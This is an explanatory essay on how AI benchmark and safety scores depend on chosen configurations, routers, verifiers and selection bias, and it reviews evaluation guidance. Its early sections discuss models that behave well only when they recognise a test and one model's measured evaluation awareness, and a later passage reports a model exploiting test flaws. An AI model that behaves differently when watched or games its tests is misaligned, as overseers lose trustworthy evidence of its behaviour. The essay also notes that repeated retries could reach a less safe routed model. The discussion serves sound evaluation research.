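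Suppose a well-behaved checkpoint always passes, and the model is initially as likely to be badly behaved as well behaved. One pass by a checkpoint chosen in advance then lowers the probability that the model is badly behaved from 50% to 7%, while a pass found by searching through up to 20 checkpoints lowers it only to 44%. Checkpoints from one training run resemble each other, so searching 20 of them would produce fewer lucky passes than this calculation assumes, but a pass found that way would still be weaker evidence than a pass by a checkpoint chosen in advance.

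A larger test would reduce the role of luck, but a model that had learned in training to behave well only in situations that resemble the test could pass every repetition and still misbehave elsewhere.

The objection does not apply to Anthropic's main biology tests of Opus 4.6. Anthropic counted the highest score from any checkpoint, whether or not it released that checkpoint, so testing extra checkpoints gave it more chances to find a dangerous ability and made the result more cautious. Testing extra checkpoints makes a result less cautious when the developer is looking for good behaviour and releases the version that shows it.

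Anthropic researchers have replied to the objection as it applies to Claude Opus 4, released in 2025. They said that they had not trained hard against their alignment assessment, and that much of the assessment came from testers who adapted their questions to the model. They also examined early checkpoints, which would have given a deceptive model more chances to slip up. They conceded that the problem would return if a developer kept training until its best testers found nothing. They added that the decision to release Opus 4 rested on its limited abilities, and that the alignment assessment was used to find warning signs.

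That last reply is harder to make for more capable models, so developers now need other evidence of good behaviour. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) claims that the company's models are very unlikely to have severe, widespread misalignment that nobody has noticed. It bases this on its alignment assessment, experience with earlier models, experiments with training processes designed to produce misalignment, and an examination of how Anthropic trained these models. Together these make a stronger argument than passing the assessment alone, though experience with earlier models may itself depend on similar tests.

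Developers can also keep some tests out of the training process. A test gives the clearest evidence the first time it runs on a model that nobody has adjusted to pass it. If the model fails and the developer uses the failure to guide further training, a second run is weaker evidence. A first-time pass on the alignment evaluation that OpenAI introduced as a condition for using GPT-6 Astra internally would therefore mean more than a pass after several rounds of fixes.

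New questions are less useful if the model can tell that they are a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines this problem in the system card for Mythos 5.2. Anthropic's researchers studied the model's internal activity during automated behaviour tests. In 43% of transcripts, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1, they found evidence that the model treated the situation as a test and that this influenced a choice it made. cheema finds the wording of these results unclear and objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, this awareness changed the model's behaviour.

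The size of the effect depends on which transcripts are involved. Suppose the tests found misbehaviour in 1% of all transcripts, and none in the 43%. The rate in the remaining 57% would be about 1.8%, which is not drastically higher. If the model recognised a test mainly in the scenarios that offered the strongest temptation to misbehave, the rate in similar real situations could be much higher than 1.8%.

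## When a blend is a system that can be deployed

Some blended scores describe real systems. If a product can choose among several configurations without knowing the reference answers, customers get the results of those choices. An evaluator should then score the whole product, including its wrong choices, and count the cost of everything it runs. A set of configurations with a fixed rule for choosing among them is one larger configuration, and it can score higher than any of its parts. The combined FrontierMath score of 57% was calculated without such a rule, and a portfolio of models needs one before anyone can use it as a single system.

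How much a rule can gain depends on what the system knows when it chooses. Shihab, Al Ahsan and Swaqeeb (2026), in *Opportunity Is Not Realizability*, express this as a pair of limits. Write $z$ for the available information, such as the text of the request, and $a_c(z)$ for configuration $c$'s success rate on items with that information. Then

$$\max_c s_c \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_c a_c(z)\Big] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_c x_{c,i}\Big]$$

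The left side is the score of the best single configuration, and the right side is the score from picking the best configuration for each item. The middle term is the highest score that any rule using only $z$ can reach. It equals the left side if the same configuration is the best choice for every value of $z$, and the right side if $z$ always identifies a configuration that will succeed, where one exists.

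### Checking the answers

In the ten-task test, A solves tasks 1 to 6 and B solves tasks 5 to 10. Suppose a system runs A on every task, has a verifier check the answer, and submits B's answer whenever the verifier rejects A's. With a perfect verifier, the system scores 100%, which equals the per-item best. It needs 14 runs, because B runs only on tasks 7 to 10. For formally stated theorems, a proof checker is close to a perfect verifier, since it accepts only valid proofs.

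Most verifiers make mistakes. If one accepts 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, the system scores 88% on average.

| Tasks | A's answer | B's answer | Chance that the system succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | Right | Wrong | 90% |
| 5–6 | Right | Right | 100% |
| 7–10 | Wrong | Right | 80% |

A verifier that accepted right and wrong answers equally often would bring the score down to 60%, no better than A alone.

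Shihab and colleagues used a verifier to choose among eight small models' answers to ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions. The best single model scored 87.3% and the verifier's choices scored 89.3%. Picking a correct answer whenever any model gave one would have scored 97.0%. The verifier gained 2 of a possible 9.7 points, and the system had to run all eight models to get them. Shihab and colleagues report that the verifier failed on the other benchmarks.

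In *The Capability Frontier*, Fowler, Smith and colleagues (2026) tested 21 models on 16 benchmarks and calculated that choosing perfectly among the models and their repeated attempts would remove 82% of the errors made by each benchmark's best model. The researchers, several of whom work at Martian, a company that develops model routers, call such gains "achievable today", but their calculation assumes a judge that never makes a mistake and costs nothing. Their careful correction for selection bias removes luck from the estimate, but a user would still have no way to tell which answer is right.

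### Taking a vote

A vote needs no verifier, because the system submits the most common answer. With only A and B, the vote is tied on eight of the ten tasks, and breaking the ties at random gives an average score of 60%.

A third configuration, C, can break the ties. Assume that all wrong answers to a task are the same. A and B are both right on tasks 5 and 6, so they win those votes whatever C answers, and C decides the other eight.

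| What C solves | C's own score | Score of the vote |
|---|---|---|
| Six of the eight disputed tasks | 60% | 80% |
| Tasks 5 and 6 and four disputed tasks | 60% | 60% |
| Tasks 5 and 6 only | 20% | 20% |

Voting helps only if the right answer gets the most votes, so a poor third configuration can make the system perform worse than A or B alone. The system also needs three runs on every task. Running A repeatedly would not help here, because A always misses the same four tasks.

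### Choosing from the request

A router avoids most of the extra computation by picking one configuration before any of them answers. Suppose tasks 1 to 5 are about coding and tasks 6 to 10 are about mathematics. A router then only needs to recognise each task's subject to send coding to A and mathematics to B and score 100%, the per-benchmark best.

A router's mistakes matter only on items that some configurations solve and others miss. Let $D$ be the share of such items, $L$ the gap between the per-item best and the best single configuration, and $e$ the share of the disputed items on which the router picks a configuration that fails. Cakiroglu, Dalkilic and Kurban (2026), in *Oracle Gaps in Reliability Coverage*, show that

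$$\text{gain over the best single configuration} = L - D\,e$$

In the ten-task test, $L$ is 40 points and $D$ is 80%. A router that picks wrongly on a quarter of the disputed tasks gains 20 points and scores 80%. One that picks wrongly on half of them gains nothing.

Cakiroglu and colleagues applied this to five versions of a small vision-language model, trained on the same geometry problems with different random seeds. They counted a problem as solved if a version succeeded on at least 10% of its 16 attempts. The versions disagreed on 23.3% of the 240 test problems, and taking the best version for each problem gave a score 11.3 points above that of the best single version. To beat the best single version, a router would have had to pick a version that solved the problem on more than 51.8% of the disputed problems.

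Most of that gap was probably luck. When Cakiroglu and colleagues shuffled the recorded successes among the five versions, which removed any real differences in skill, the average gap was still 9.6 points. Routing, voting and random mixing produced no detectable gain. In a separate trial, they assigned extra successes to particular versions according to a feature of the prompt. A router then recovered 7.9 of the 14.6 available points, so routing can work when the differences are real and predictable.

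### Choosing at random

A system that picks a configuration at random for each request needs no information and achieves the average score in expectation. In the ten-task test, choosing between A and B by coin toss gives an expected score of 60%. This system is less reliable than A, which solves six tasks every time. It solves only tasks 5 and 6 every time and each of the other eight half the time.

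Random choice can also achieve the average scores in the earlier usefulness and safety example. One configuration scored 95 for usefulness and 60 for safety, and the other scored 60 and 95. A system that picks between them by coin toss for each request has an expected score of 77.5 on both measures, above the pass mark of 75.

The coin toss is good enough if the safety requirement limits the total number of harmful responses. But every request still goes to a configuration that fails one of the two requirements, and a user who can retry can keep going until they reach the less safe one. Suppose the safety score is the share of harmful requests that a configuration refuses. Someone who sends the same request five times has a 97% chance of reaching the less safe configuration at least once. If a user keeps retrying harmful requests, the system's safety is therefore close to that configuration's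 score of 60, or lower if the safer configuration answers some requests that the other refuses. Assigning each user permanently to one configuration would prevent this, but half the users would always have the less safe one.

The same idea is familiar from classifiers such as spam filters. A filter's operating point consists of the share of spam it catches and the share of genuine mail it blocks. Choosing at random between two filters can produce any operating point on the straight line between theirs. With more filters, random choice can produce any point in their convex hull, the smallest convex set that contains all their points. A weighted average of configurations lies in the convex hull of those configurations, so random choice can achieve it in expectation. A system can get beyond the hull only by using information about the request.

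*VidRouteBench* (2026) measures how far a router can exceed the hull by choosing settings for video generation. Averaged over eight budgets, the router's quality score was 0.188 above the hull, while perfect choices would have scored 0.642 above it. A router trained on shuffled quality labels gained only 0.010, so the real router was using information in the prompts. The same method found almost nothing to exploit in a pool of twelve closed models with one configuration each. The paper attributes this to the lack of both cheap and expensive settings in that pool, since the gain comes from using the prompt to predict when a cheap setting will be good enough, which is often possible.

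### How close real routers come

*LLMRouterBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared routers on ten benchmarks with 13 leading models of 2025, training the routers on 70% of the questions and testing them on the rest.

| Rule for choosing the model | Average score | Cost of the chosen answers |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 53.5 | $52 |
| GPT-5 for every question | 66.0 | $126 |
| Best router | 68.6 | $124 |
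| Best model for each benchmark | 69.2 | $126 |
| Perfect choice for each question | 85.7 | $23 |

The best router, Avengers-Pro, groups similar questions and favours the models that did best on each group in training. It scored 2.6 points higher than GPT-5, which is 82% of the gain from using the best model for each benchmark but only 13% of the gain from picking the best model for each question. Li and colleagues chose the router's best setting using test scores, but neighbouring settings scored almost the same, so selection bias probably added little to the gain.

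The $23 for perfect choice is misleading as a price because it covers only the cheapest correct answers. Finding them by trial would mean running other models too. Running all 13 models on every question would cost about $685, plus the cost of checking the answers.

Routers are more successful at saving money. Another setting of Avengers-Pro scored 66.2 for $87, slightly higher than GPT-5 at about 30% lower cost. But OpenRouter's commercial router averaged 49.7 on the nine benchmarks it could run, compared with 65.6 for GPT-5, even though GPT-5 was one of the models it could choose.

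Other studies have found similar gaps. *The Routing Plateau* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 routing methods on five benchmarks and found that the best routers fell 10.6 to 29.4 points short of perfect choice. In Shihab and colleagues' study, the best routers recovered 7.5% to 14.4% of the available gain, and the data could not rule out a true gain of zero.

Lu and colleagues suggest that routers mostly learn which models are good overall, and so miss the questions that only a few models can answer. On a benchmark with nine models, the questions that three or fewer answered correctly were 14% of the total but accounted for 65% of the shortfall. Training on ten times as much data, with larger text encoders and more fine-tuning, raised accuracy by only 1.2 points on average. Luck explains little of the shortfall, since about 93% of it remained when they judged each model by the majority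 of ten attempts instead of one. Nine different models probably differ in skill more than five versions of the same model.

A simple lookup table did much better in Lee's *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type* (2026). Lee gave 14 recent models 294 questions covering seven task types in three languages. Each model answered every question twice, and a question counted as correct only if both answers were right.

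| Rule for choosing the model | Questions solved |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 for every question | 245 |
| One model for each type of task | 266 |
| One model for each type and language | 268 |
| Perfect choice for each question | 274 |

Knowing the type of task closed 21 questions of the 29-question gap. However, Lee chose the models and scored them on the same questions, so the score of 266 is probably too high. Each type's questions also came from a single source, and a real system would have to recognise the type from the request. The table that Lee adopted, which uses the cheaper model when two are nearly tied, solved 262 questions for $3.33, while Opus 5 cost $7.69.

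Routing may be harder for agents that usually fail. *Routing Is Least Learnable Where It Is Most Valuable* (2026) studied web agents that succeeded on 2% to 36% of tasks, and none of its routing methods closed the gap with perfect routing. A router learns from successes, and these agents produced few. The paper predicts that routing will work better for agents that solve most of their tasks.

### The GPT-5 router

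OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a routed product with a very large number of users. At launch, ChatGPT combined a fast model, gpt-5-main, with a slower reasoning model, gpt-5-thinking. A router chose between them based on the type and complexity of the conversation, the need for tools, and explicit requests such as "think hard about this". OpenAI trained the router on signals that included users switching models, their preferences between responses, and measured correctness. Smaller versions of the models took over when a user reached a usage limit.

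The router works without reference answers, so the product is a deployable configuration. But many of the scores in the card belong to its separate models. These are the results on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, without web access:

| Model | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 55% | 40% |
| gpt-5-main | 46% | 47% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% |

If the router sent 80% of these questions to gpt-5-main and the rest to gpt-5-thinking, without regard to which model would answer correctly, ChatGPT would get about 48% right. Its score would be higher with a better router and could be much lower for a user who had reached the limit. Measuring the accuracy users received would require testing the whole product.

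For safety, the weaker model's score matters more than the average. On jailbreak prompts about non-violent crime, gpt-5-thinking avoided unsafe responses 99.5% of the time and gpt-5-main 93.4%. Because the router takes a prompt's wording into account when choosing a model, someone seeking an unsafe response might be able to steer a request to gpt-5-main. A claim that ChatGPT as a whole resists these prompts should therefore use gpt-5-main's 93.4%.

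OpenAI also offered gpt-5-thinking-pro, which runs gpt-5-thinking with extra parallel computing. It did not repeat the safety tests with this setting because it considered the gpt-5-thinking results "strong proxies". Repeating some of the tests would have checked that assumption.

### A scaffold for each task

A system can also create a new configuration for each task. In Zhang, Wang and colleagues' *Turbo Harness* (2026), an automated search first finds a scaffold that works well overall. A language model then turns the records of that search into a playbook of which changes helped or hurt, and under what conditions. For each new task, a small editing model reads the task and the playbook and modifies the scaffold's code once. The main model then makes a single attempt.

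The editing model never sees the reference answer or the result of an earlier attempt at the task, so a customer could get this score even though every task may have a different scaffold.

| Test | Main model | Same scaffold for every task | Scaffold edited for each task |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-smith-MR, 50 software issues | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 70.7% | 88.0% |
| SWE-smith-MR, 50 software issues | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 50.7% | 64.0% |
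| SWE-bench Verified, 150 issues | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 38.4% | 54.4% |
| SWE-bench Verified, 150 issues | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.7% | 59.3% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1, 44 tasks | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50.5% | 55.5% |

The gain on Terminal-Bench is only about two tasks. The SWE-smith-MR test issues came from the same 25 software projects as the training issues, so those gains may not carry over to unfamiliar projects.

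Two training tasks from Terminal-Bench show why one scaffold may not suit every task. Forcing the model to use a tool on every turn led it to solve a chess problem but fail a task about a compiled program. Applying this setting to every task lowered the overall score.

The small editing model needed both the playbook and training to raise the pass rate. With Claude Haiku 4.5 as the main model on SWE-smith-MR, the pass rate was 50.7% for the unedited scaffold, 50.0% when the editing model had only the playbook, 49.3% when it had only training, and 64.0% when it had both. Larger editing models raised the pass rate with the playbook alone, to 55.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 61.3% for Claude Opus 4.6.

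With Gemini on SWE-smith-MR, the cost per issue fell from $0.31 to $0.05. These figures cover only the main model, not the editing model, the original search or the training. The editing model is small and runs once per task, so it probably adds little. The search and training could cost more than a customer with few tasks would save.

A customer might not be able to match the score reported for Reflection, one of the rival methods in the study. Reflection makes a second attempt if the first was not fully successful, and Zhang and colleagues count the better of the two results. A deployed version would need to know whether the first attempt had succeeded. Even with this advantage, Reflection averaged 47.5 on four agent benchmarks, compared with 56.1 for Turbo Harness.

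## Checking a headline score against the configurations behind it

A reader who has every configuration's result on every item can usually work out how an evaluator produced a headline score. The check has six steps.

1. List the configuration behind every number: checkpoint, prompt, sampling settings, scaffold and safeguards. Note how many attempts each item got and how the evaluator combined them.
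2. Find the table with a row for each configuration and a column for each item, or ask the evaluator for it. Count the runs in each cell, including any that never finished.
3. Calculate the scores of the best single configuration and the worst one, the mean, and the per-item best. See which of them matches the headline.
4. Apply the whole pass rule to each row and count the rows that pass.
5. Choose the best configuration on one set of items and score it on the rest.
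6. Confirm that the chosen configuration is the one the developer released. If the product combines several configurations, treat the product as a configuration and give it its own row.

### The procedure on the ten-task test

In the ten-task test, A solves tasks 1 to 6 and B solves tasks 5 to 10. Every score in the third step is 60% except the per-item best, which is 100%, so a headline score of 100% cannot be A's score, B's score or an average of their full results. There are still several ways to get 100%, and other ways of combining the results would give a different headline score.

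| What the evaluator did | Headline | What exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Counted a task as solved if A or B solved it | 100% | The headline matches the per-item best and neither row |
| Reported A's score on tasks 1–5 and B's on tasks 6–10 under one name | 100% on both halves | Two configurations stand behind one name |
| Ran A only on tasks 1–5 and B only on tasks 6–10, then pooled the runs | 100% | Half the cells in the table are empty |
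| Averaged A and B on each half and required 50% on both | 60% on both halves, a pass | Neither row reaches 50% on both halves |
| Chose the better configuration on five random tasks and reported its score on those five | 71% on average | The same configuration averages 49% on the other five |
| Tested A but released a different configuration, C | 60% | The tested and released versions differ |

The 71% comes from selection bias. Suppose the evaluator draws tasks 1, 2, 3, 5 and 7. A solves four of them and B solves two, so the evaluator chooses A and reports 80%. A solves only two of the other five tasks, or 40%. Over all 252 ways of drawing five tasks, the winner averages 71.4% on the tasks used to choose it, just above the pass mark of 70%, and 48.6% on the rest. The second figure is below the 60% that A and B each score on all ten tasks because the five drawn tend to include more of the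 tasks the winner solves, which leaves fewer among the rest. A longer test would bring both figures closer to 60%.

The draw should be random. An evaluator who instead used tasks 1 to 5 to choose a configuration would pick A, which scores 100% on those tasks but 20% on tasks 6 to 10.

A headline score of 100% can also be correct. If a product falls back on B whenever a perfect verifier rejects A's answer, that product has its own row in the table, with ten 1s.

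### When only the published scores are available

Many reports give one score per configuration and no results for individual items. Those scores still limit what the per-item best could be:

$$\max_c s_c \;\le\; \text{per-item best} \;\le\; \min\Big(1,\; \sum_c s_c\Big)$$

The upper limit holds because the configurations together cannot solve more items than the sum of what each solves. For A and B, the range is 60% to 100%. For the two leading SWE-bench submissions, it is 79.2% to 100%, and the true figure is 82.8%, near the bottom. The range is usually too wide to be very useful, so it is worth asking for the full table.

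Arithmetic can also show that a score is a blend. A single run on ten tasks, each marked right or wrong, can only score a multiple of 10%, so a headline score of 65% must come from several runs, partial credit or unequal weights.

The workplace benchmark *SQBench* publishes enough detail for a reader to rebuild its top score. It has 100 tasks on basic abilities, 60 on longer workflows and 60 set in particular industries, and these groups count for 20%, 60% and 20% of the headline. The leading configuration, Kimi K3, passed 61, 43 and 16 tasks:

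$$0.2 \times 61.0 + 0.6 \times 71.7 + 0.2 \times 26.7 \approx 60.5\%$$

Kimi K3 passed 120 of the 220 tasks, or 54.5%. The headline score is higher because it gives extra weight to workflows, where Kimi K3 did best. *SQBench* set the weights in advance and reports both figures, so readers can choose the one that suits their use.

### Fixing the choices in advance

*SQBench* also avoids several kinds of blending results. It fixed its list of 27 configurations before analysing the results, ran each one once on every task, and did not pick the best of several answers or repair any work afterwards. A task passes only if the work is complete and the run triggers none of the listed risks, such as citing an unverifiable source. Of 2,348 complete results, 113 failed because of a risk. Separate averages for completeness and risk would not have identified them.

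Listing each level of reasoning effort separately revealed a large gap for one model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which scored 47.1% at high effort and 36.8% at maximum. A single row for the model could have shown either figure or their mean of 42%. The gap comes mostly from workflows, where the model passed 36 tasks at high effort and 26 at maximum. Each effort level was run only once, so some of the gap may be luck.

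Among the top three configurations, the best score in each group is 63.0% on basic abilities, 71.7% on workflows and 28.3% on industry tasks. Each comes from a different model, and combining them gives an overall score of 61.3%, which none of the three achieved. This is only 0.7 points above Kimi K3's actual score, because Kimi K3 was close to the best in every group.

Even with a fixed list, the top score has selection bias because it is the highest of 27. Kimi K3 leads the next configuration by 2.9 points, but its score has a standard error of about 3.8 points if the tasks are a random sample of similar work. A confidence set of possible winners would probably contain several models.

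Researchers who compare training methods also need a fixed rule for choosing checkpoints. They can choose each method's checkpoint using questions kept separate from the benchmarks, as *AIPO* does, or compare all methods after the same amount of training. Comparing after equal training prevents them from picking a checkpoint that scored well by chance, but it can favour a method that learns quickly over one that ends up better. Choosing on separate questions avoids this bias, but researchers have to reserve those questions for the purpose.

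*AIPO* also illustrates why it matters which configuration a score describes. During training, the model can query three helper agents for advice. One of them sees the reference answer and uses it to write short background documents. If that helper stayed during testing, the score would depend on access to the right answers, and nobody could deploy the system. *AIPO* removes all three helpers after training, so its scores describe the model alone.

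When a paper reports every configuration, the results sometimes show that the choice between them doesn't affect the conclusion. *Privileged Likelihood is not Automatically Value* (Nguyen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested five ways of giving a model credit for individual words during training. On a set of competition mathematics problems, the five averaged between 24.2% and 33.9% over four attempts, while ordinary training on right and wrong answers reached 64.2%. The best of the five was 30 points behind, so no way of choosing among them could reverse the result. The finding applies only to that mathematics experiment, because a related method improved a different model on biology questions.

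### Fifteen configurations on GAIA

Starace's scaffold comparison shows what a reader can learn from a table that lists every configuration. He registered his hypotheses before collecting the data. He paired each of five models with each of three scaffolds and planned for all 15 configurations to attempt 139 GAIA questions three times each, for a total of 6,255 runs.

The scaffolds organise the work differently. In ReAct, the model alternates between thinking and using tools. Planner-Actor-Rater gives the model three roles, so that it plans, acts and then reviews the answer. Planner-then-executor has the model write a full plan and then carry it out from a fresh prompt. These are the scores on the 86 harder questions, with unfinished runs counted as wrong:

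| Model | ReAct | Planner-Actor-Rater | Planner-then-executor | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 76.4% | 77.9% | 82.2% | 78.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.4% | 75.2% | 86.0% | 76.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.8% | 69.8% | 65.5% | 63.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.3% | 62.0% | 59.7% | 58.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.4% | 42.6% | 22.5% | 32.2% |

Gemini has the best configuration, but GPT-5.5 has a higher mean score and a higher worst score. A team that can choose its scaffold should consider Gemini with planner-then-executor, also the cheapest configuration at $0.23 per correct answer. A team that doesn't know which scaffold it will use is safer with GPT-5.5.

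Comparing models' scores from different scaffolds can be badly misleading. If one laboratory had tested Opus with Planner-Actor-Rater and another Gemini with ReAct, the two models would have looked nearly equal, at 69.8% and 69.4%. When both models use the same scaffold, Gemini leads by 5 to 21 points. Starace concludes that scores from a single scaffold are "scaffold-conditional point estimates, not model properties".

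The software defect caused most of the 348 unfinished runs, all of them by Claude models, so the table understates Claude's scores in the two planning scaffolds. ReAct, the simplest scaffold, had different tools, but that cannot explain every gap. The other two scaffolds had identical tools, yet Gemini scored 11 points higher in one than in the other, and Haiku scored 20 points lower in that same one.

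Starace had expected more capable models to depend less on the scaffold. This held on the easier questions, where the gap between the best and worst scaffold, excluding runs affected by the defect, was 25 points for Haiku, 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus. On the harder questions the gaps were 26, 22 and 28 points, so an evaluator can't assume that the scaffold will stop mattering as models improve.

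He recommends running at least one alternative scaffold as a low-effort check on any headline score. This will catch many fragile scores but can miss some. On the easier questions, Haiku scored 45.9% with both ReAct and Planner-Actor-Rater, but 22.6% with planner-then-executor. An evaluator who had tested only the first two would have concluded that the scaffold made no difference.

A scaffold can also handle so much of a task that the model hardly affects the score. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* describes a data-collection test in which the scaffold retried failed requests, removed duplicates and submitted the results. Kimi and Claude each scored 97.5, and a script with no language model scored 96.8. The scoring program added to the problem by giving invented records the same mark as correct ones. Once the researchers left the scaffold's decisions to the model and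 compared the records with the true data, eight models scored between 0 and 0.974 out of 1. Adding a row for the scaffold with no model, or with a very weak one, is an easy way to find this problem.

### What evaluators and official bodies ask for

Researchers have asked for fuller results for years. In *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI* (2023), Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues argued that aggregate metrics and lack of access to the underlying results limit what people can understand about AI systems. Guidance published in 2026 turns parts of this argument into practical advice.

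OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) ties the choice of configuration to the claim an evaluator wants to make.

| Claim | Recommended setup |
|---|---|
| A system can do a certain kind of task | The strongest credible scaffold, tools and budget that a capable user would have |
| One system outperforms another | The same tasks, scoring and budget, in one shared scaffold or a fixed set chosen in advance |
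| Safeguards withstand misuse | The strongest credible attack by the kind of adversary in question |

OpenAI asks for reports to include the model, reasoning setting, tools, scaffold and safeguards, as well as the budget in time, money, text and attempts. This covers most of the first step of the procedure. The list does not specifically include results for individual items, so readers of a report that meets it might still be unable to tell whether two configurations solved the same tasks.

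The guidance also asks evaluators to check that recorded successes are real. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take people about 13 hours. After METR excluded successes in which the model had exploited a flaw in the test, the estimate fell to about 6 hours. A table of results for every configuration and item would contain the same error if nobody had read the transcripts.

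OpenAI suggests its own coding tool, Codex, as one possible shared scaffold. Codex is open source, which makes tests easier to repeat. But it may suit OpenAI's models better than competitors' models, so an evaluator comparing companies should include at least one scaffold that OpenAI didn't make. The guidance allows this because it accepts a fixed set of scaffolds.

The most detailed advice on choosing a configuration comes from a group of government institutes with ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) tells evaluators to divide the items into three separate sets:

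| Set | Suggested size | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Exploratory | 2 to 5 items | Trying things out by hand |
| Tuning | 70–80% of items | Choosing prompts and settings |
| Evaluation | 20–30% of items | The final reported score only |

The document calls tuning on the same items used for the final score "one of the most common and consequential mistakes" in this kind of work. It recommends that evaluators record the settings they tried and discarded, which would show readers how many configurations the winner beat. It also recommends that they state how they combined repeated attempts at each item and keep full logs that label each run as trial or final. Its recommended measures are mean accuracy for typical performance and worst-case figures for assessing risk.

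Holding items back makes the final score noisier. On a 200-item benchmark, an evaluation set of 50 items gives a standard error of about 7 points for a model that is right half the time, compared with 3.5 points for the full test. That is a large loss of precision in exchange for removing the 5.4-point bias that comes from choosing the best of ten equally good, independently tested configurations. The Network describes its percentages as a rule of thumb and notes that the absolute number of tuning items usually matters more. An evaluator with few items could instead repeat the split many times and average the results, as in the study of 75 training runs.

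The US standards agency NIST released a draft guide, AI 800-2, in January 2026 and invited comments until the end of March. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* explains that the guide is voluntary and covers choosing benchmarks, running tests, and analyzing and reporting results. According to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), which quotes the draft, evaluators should "consider reporting both aggregate statistics and item-level results". Because they need only "consider" this, evaluators could publish just an average and still follow the draft. The draft also treats releasing transcripts as an emerging practice and recommends that evaluators qualify their claims.

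In their comment, Princeton University researchers want NIST to go further. They ran each task five times in their own study of 14 models, and they recommend reporting how much each task's result varies between runs. This can reveal differences between two agents with the same average. One may fail the same tasks every time, so a company can route those tasks to a person, while the other fails unpredictably.

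Another NIST publication, AI 800-3, distinguishes a model's accuracy on a fixed benchmark from its accuracy on similar questions. If A gives the same answers every time, 60% is its exact accuracy on the ten tasks. As an estimate of A's accuracy on other tasks of the same kind, 60% has a standard error of about 15 points. Anyone who compares a headline score with a pass mark should decide which kind of accuracy the mark refers to.

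### What a full check costs

The number of runs is the number of configurations times the number of items times the number of attempts per item. Starace's GAIA study took 6,255 runs to test 15 configurations, and testing only one the same way would have taken 417. *SQBench* used a similar total, 5,940 runs, to cover 27 configurations, but unlike the GAIA results, its results can't be used to estimate how much any configuration varies between runs. An evaluator with less money could run every configuration once on a random sample of items, then repeat runs only for configurations that are close to the pass mark or likely to be released. The final score should then come from fresh runs on items outside the sample, or selection bias will return.

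Publishing results for individual items can help developers cheat. Suppose a private test has multiple-choice questions with four options, and the operator tells entrants which of their answers were right. A developer could submit A for every question, then B, then C, and would then have the entire answer key, because any question still wrong must have the answer D. An overall score would reveal far less. Operators can limit the number of entries or release the detailed results only after a test has closed.

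*SQBench* keeps its full prompts, input files, reference answers and scoring code private to prevent leaks, so outsiders cannot check the marking. It could still publish a grid of passes and fails with anonymous task numbers, which would let them calculate the per-item best and test a winner on separate tasks. Transcripts are harder to share because they usually contain the questions, but an independent auditor could read them under a confidentiality agreement.

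Insisting on one fixed configuration creates a different problem, because it may suit some models badly. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 did better in long cybersecurity exercises when the scaffold condensed earlier work to keep important details available. A standard scaffold without this feature would have understated what the model could do. A low token limit can also understate performance. When the UK's AI Security Institute raised the limit in similar exercises from 10 million to 100 million tokens, or pieces of text, performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the highest limit.

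Under the Network's approach to this problem, evaluators should always mark answers in the same way, but may adapt prompts and settings to each model when the aim is to find out what it can do. Each adapted setup then needs its own row, and evaluators should give every model a similar amount of tuning so that selection bias does not favour the model with the most prompts to choose from.
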